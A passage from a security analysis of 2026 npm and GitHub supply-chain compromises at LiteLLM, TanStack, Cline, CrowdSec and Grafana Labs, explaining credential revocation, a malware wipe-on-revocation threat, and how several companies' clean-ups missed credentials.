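Containing a compromise can mean stopping releases and locking people out. In March, LiteLLM paused releases until it could publish version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline. In October, it locked its public registries against new images. Wang recounts that once LiteLLM suspected stolen GitHub accounts, it removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure was safe. This stopped all normal work, but LiteLLM did not yet know which identities the attacker had.

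Companies need to copy their logs early because attackers delete them. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM began deleting logs 14 minutes after the malicious release. Even if no logs are deleted, a company that learns of a theft months later may find that its logs no longer go back far enough.

The team has to revoke more credentials than the secrets in the workflow. Shai-Hulud searches 469 places for credentials, and some of those it finds give access to other secret stores. A Vault token, for example, exposes every secret it gives access to. The team has to trace each chain of access to its end and treat every credential in it as stolen.

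Issuing a new credential does not necessarily disable the old one, as the Trivy team's incomplete clean-up showed. Replacing credentials too early can also fail, because malware that is still running can steal the new ones. Revoking the old credentials first may interrupt a service until its programs receive new ones, so companies are tempted to leave the old ones active for a while, and an attacker can use them during that time.

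Cline's audit shows that the last step can be done more or less thoroughly. Cline downloaded each npm package from the period of exposure and compared it file by file with the source code. For its editor extensions, it checked that every version matched a tag and an authorised workflow run. The second check is weaker because Cline's nightly workflows had restored tampered cache entries, and an extension altered through the cache would still have come from an authorised run.

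### The threat to wipe the computer

The TanStack malware made it dangerous to revoke a stolen GitHub token before isolating the machine. According to Semgrep, the malware may leave a program running in the background that regularly checks whether the token still works. The malware contained a warning that revoking the token would wipe the owner's computer.

Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026), citing Orca Security, reports that the program checked every 60 seconds whether GitHub had revoked the token and, if so, deleted the user's home folder. The program stopped by itself after 24 hours. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026) points out that revoking the token, the correct response, is what triggers the deletion.

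A team can shut down the computer, or find and stop the program, and then revoke the token from another machine. This is better than waiting 24 hours, during which the attacker could still use the token. Shutting down erases any evidence in memory. The team should also copy or clean the disk before starting the computer normally, because the program may restart when the computer does.

Disconnecting the computer from the network may prevent the deletion, because the program could no longer detect that the token had stopped working. But that depends on how the program handles a failed check, which none of these descriptions covers.

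The threat matters most for developers' computers without recent backups, since temporary runners hold little data that could be lost. Because the program reportedly monitored only GitHub tokens, a team could revoke npm and cloud credentials immediately.

### Credentials that stayed active

Four companies left a stolen or exposed credential working long enough for an attacker to use it:

| Company | Credential | Exposed | First known misuse | Delay |
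|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | npm publishing token | By 9 February 2026 | 17 February | At least 8 days |
| LiteLLM | Master key to its agent platform | 27 May | 10 October | 136 days |
| CrowdSec | A former employee's GitHub token | 11 May or later | 22 May | Up to 11 days |
| Grafana Labs | One credential missed in a clean-up | 11 May | 14 May | 2.5 days |

A credential that expired after an hour would have been useless to the attacker in all four cases.

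After deleting the wrong token, Cline checked npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed one was still active. Cline now requires staff to test the old credential itself to confirm that it no longer works. It also publishes to npm only with OIDC tokens, so it no longer stores an npm token that staff could forget to revoke.

LiteLLM quickly noticed that it had exposed the master key in a public commit. It overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting a public commit gives little protection because someone may already have copied it. Keeping the list open until someone had tested that each old key no longer worked might have caught the oversight.

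CrowdSec, a French security company, overlooked an employee who had just left. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub Repositories* (2026) reports that the company kept the employee's GitHub access open so they could finish some work. CrowdSec says the TanStack attack had compromised this person's laptop. On 22 May, an attacker used a token from the account to copy about 170 private repositories. CrowdSec removed the account three days later, without knowing about the theft.

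CrowdSec found out on 16 September, when the code appeared on an online forum. By then the token no longer existed, and CrowdSec found no trace of it in the GitHub logs it could check, so GitHub's support staff had to reconstruct its history. CrowdSec says its checks of developers' machines had found nothing, but it evidently did not identify the former employee's laptop in time.

One credential in the repositories still worked, but it could only send messages to one topic in an Amazon notification service. Someone tried it on 17 August, so at least one outsider probably had the code a month before it became public. CrowdSec says nobody changed its code or entered its databases.

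CrowdSec (2026) announced on 17 September that no client data or names had leaked. The next day, it corrected this and disclosed that the repositories contained the email addresses of 83 users and the details of 51 potential investors. CrowdSec also initially blamed a component used within the organisation, then named the laptop in the second statement. Customers who read only the first statement would have been misinformed.

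### Grafana's two clean-ups

Grafana Labs' first clean-up also failed. Its runners executed the malware at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, about a minute after the first malicious TanStack versions reached npm. Even a one-hour cooldown on new versions would have kept the installer from selecting them at that time. The company replaced the credentials it believed were affected but missed one.

On 14 May, an attacker used an automated account to make a malicious commit, and about six hours later started copying Grafana's repositories. Grafana learned of the attack on 16 May from a ransom demand. It followed FBI advice and did not pay.

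The second clean-up was much broader:

| Time (UTC) | Action |
|---|---|
| 16 May, 17:39 | Grafana confirms the compromise |
| 19:33 | It has suspended or replaced all credentials known to be affected |
| 21:10 | It has suspended every GitHub application, including those with no sign of misuse |
| 17 May, 23:23 | It has replaced or suspended the last credential the attacker might have reached |
| 18 May, 03:08 | It starts to freeze all non-critical code changes and deployments |
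| 26 May, 10:58 | It begins to lift the freeze, one repository at a time |

Most importantly, Grafana no longer limited its response to credentials that showed evidence of compromise. This broader response took about 30 hours from confirmation, and the freeze lasted more than a week. Staff also audited 280 GitHub applications, scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering and reviewed 2,300 pull requests in one critical repository. A smaller company could not do all of this, but it would also have fewer credentials and repositories to check.

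Before a repository could leave the freeze, staff had to review it fully and connect it to a token broker. The broker issues short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, so workflows do not need to store long-lived ones. Grafana also began moving archived repositories into a separate organisation where no workflows can run.

Grafana's review is more useful to outsiders than most company statements because Grafana admitted the missed credential and gave times that others can compare. Grafana also brought in the security firm Mandiant, which could query its logs directly. Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in public organisations or in production repositories delivered to users.

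That finding is narrower than Grafana's statement that nobody had altered its codebase. The timeline in the same review lists a malicious commit and, later, the reversal of changes made through the compromised accounts. The attacker probably changed only internal repositories, perhaps to run workflows that stole more secrets. The review also does not explain why the first search missed the credential, which other companies would need to know to avoid the same mistake.
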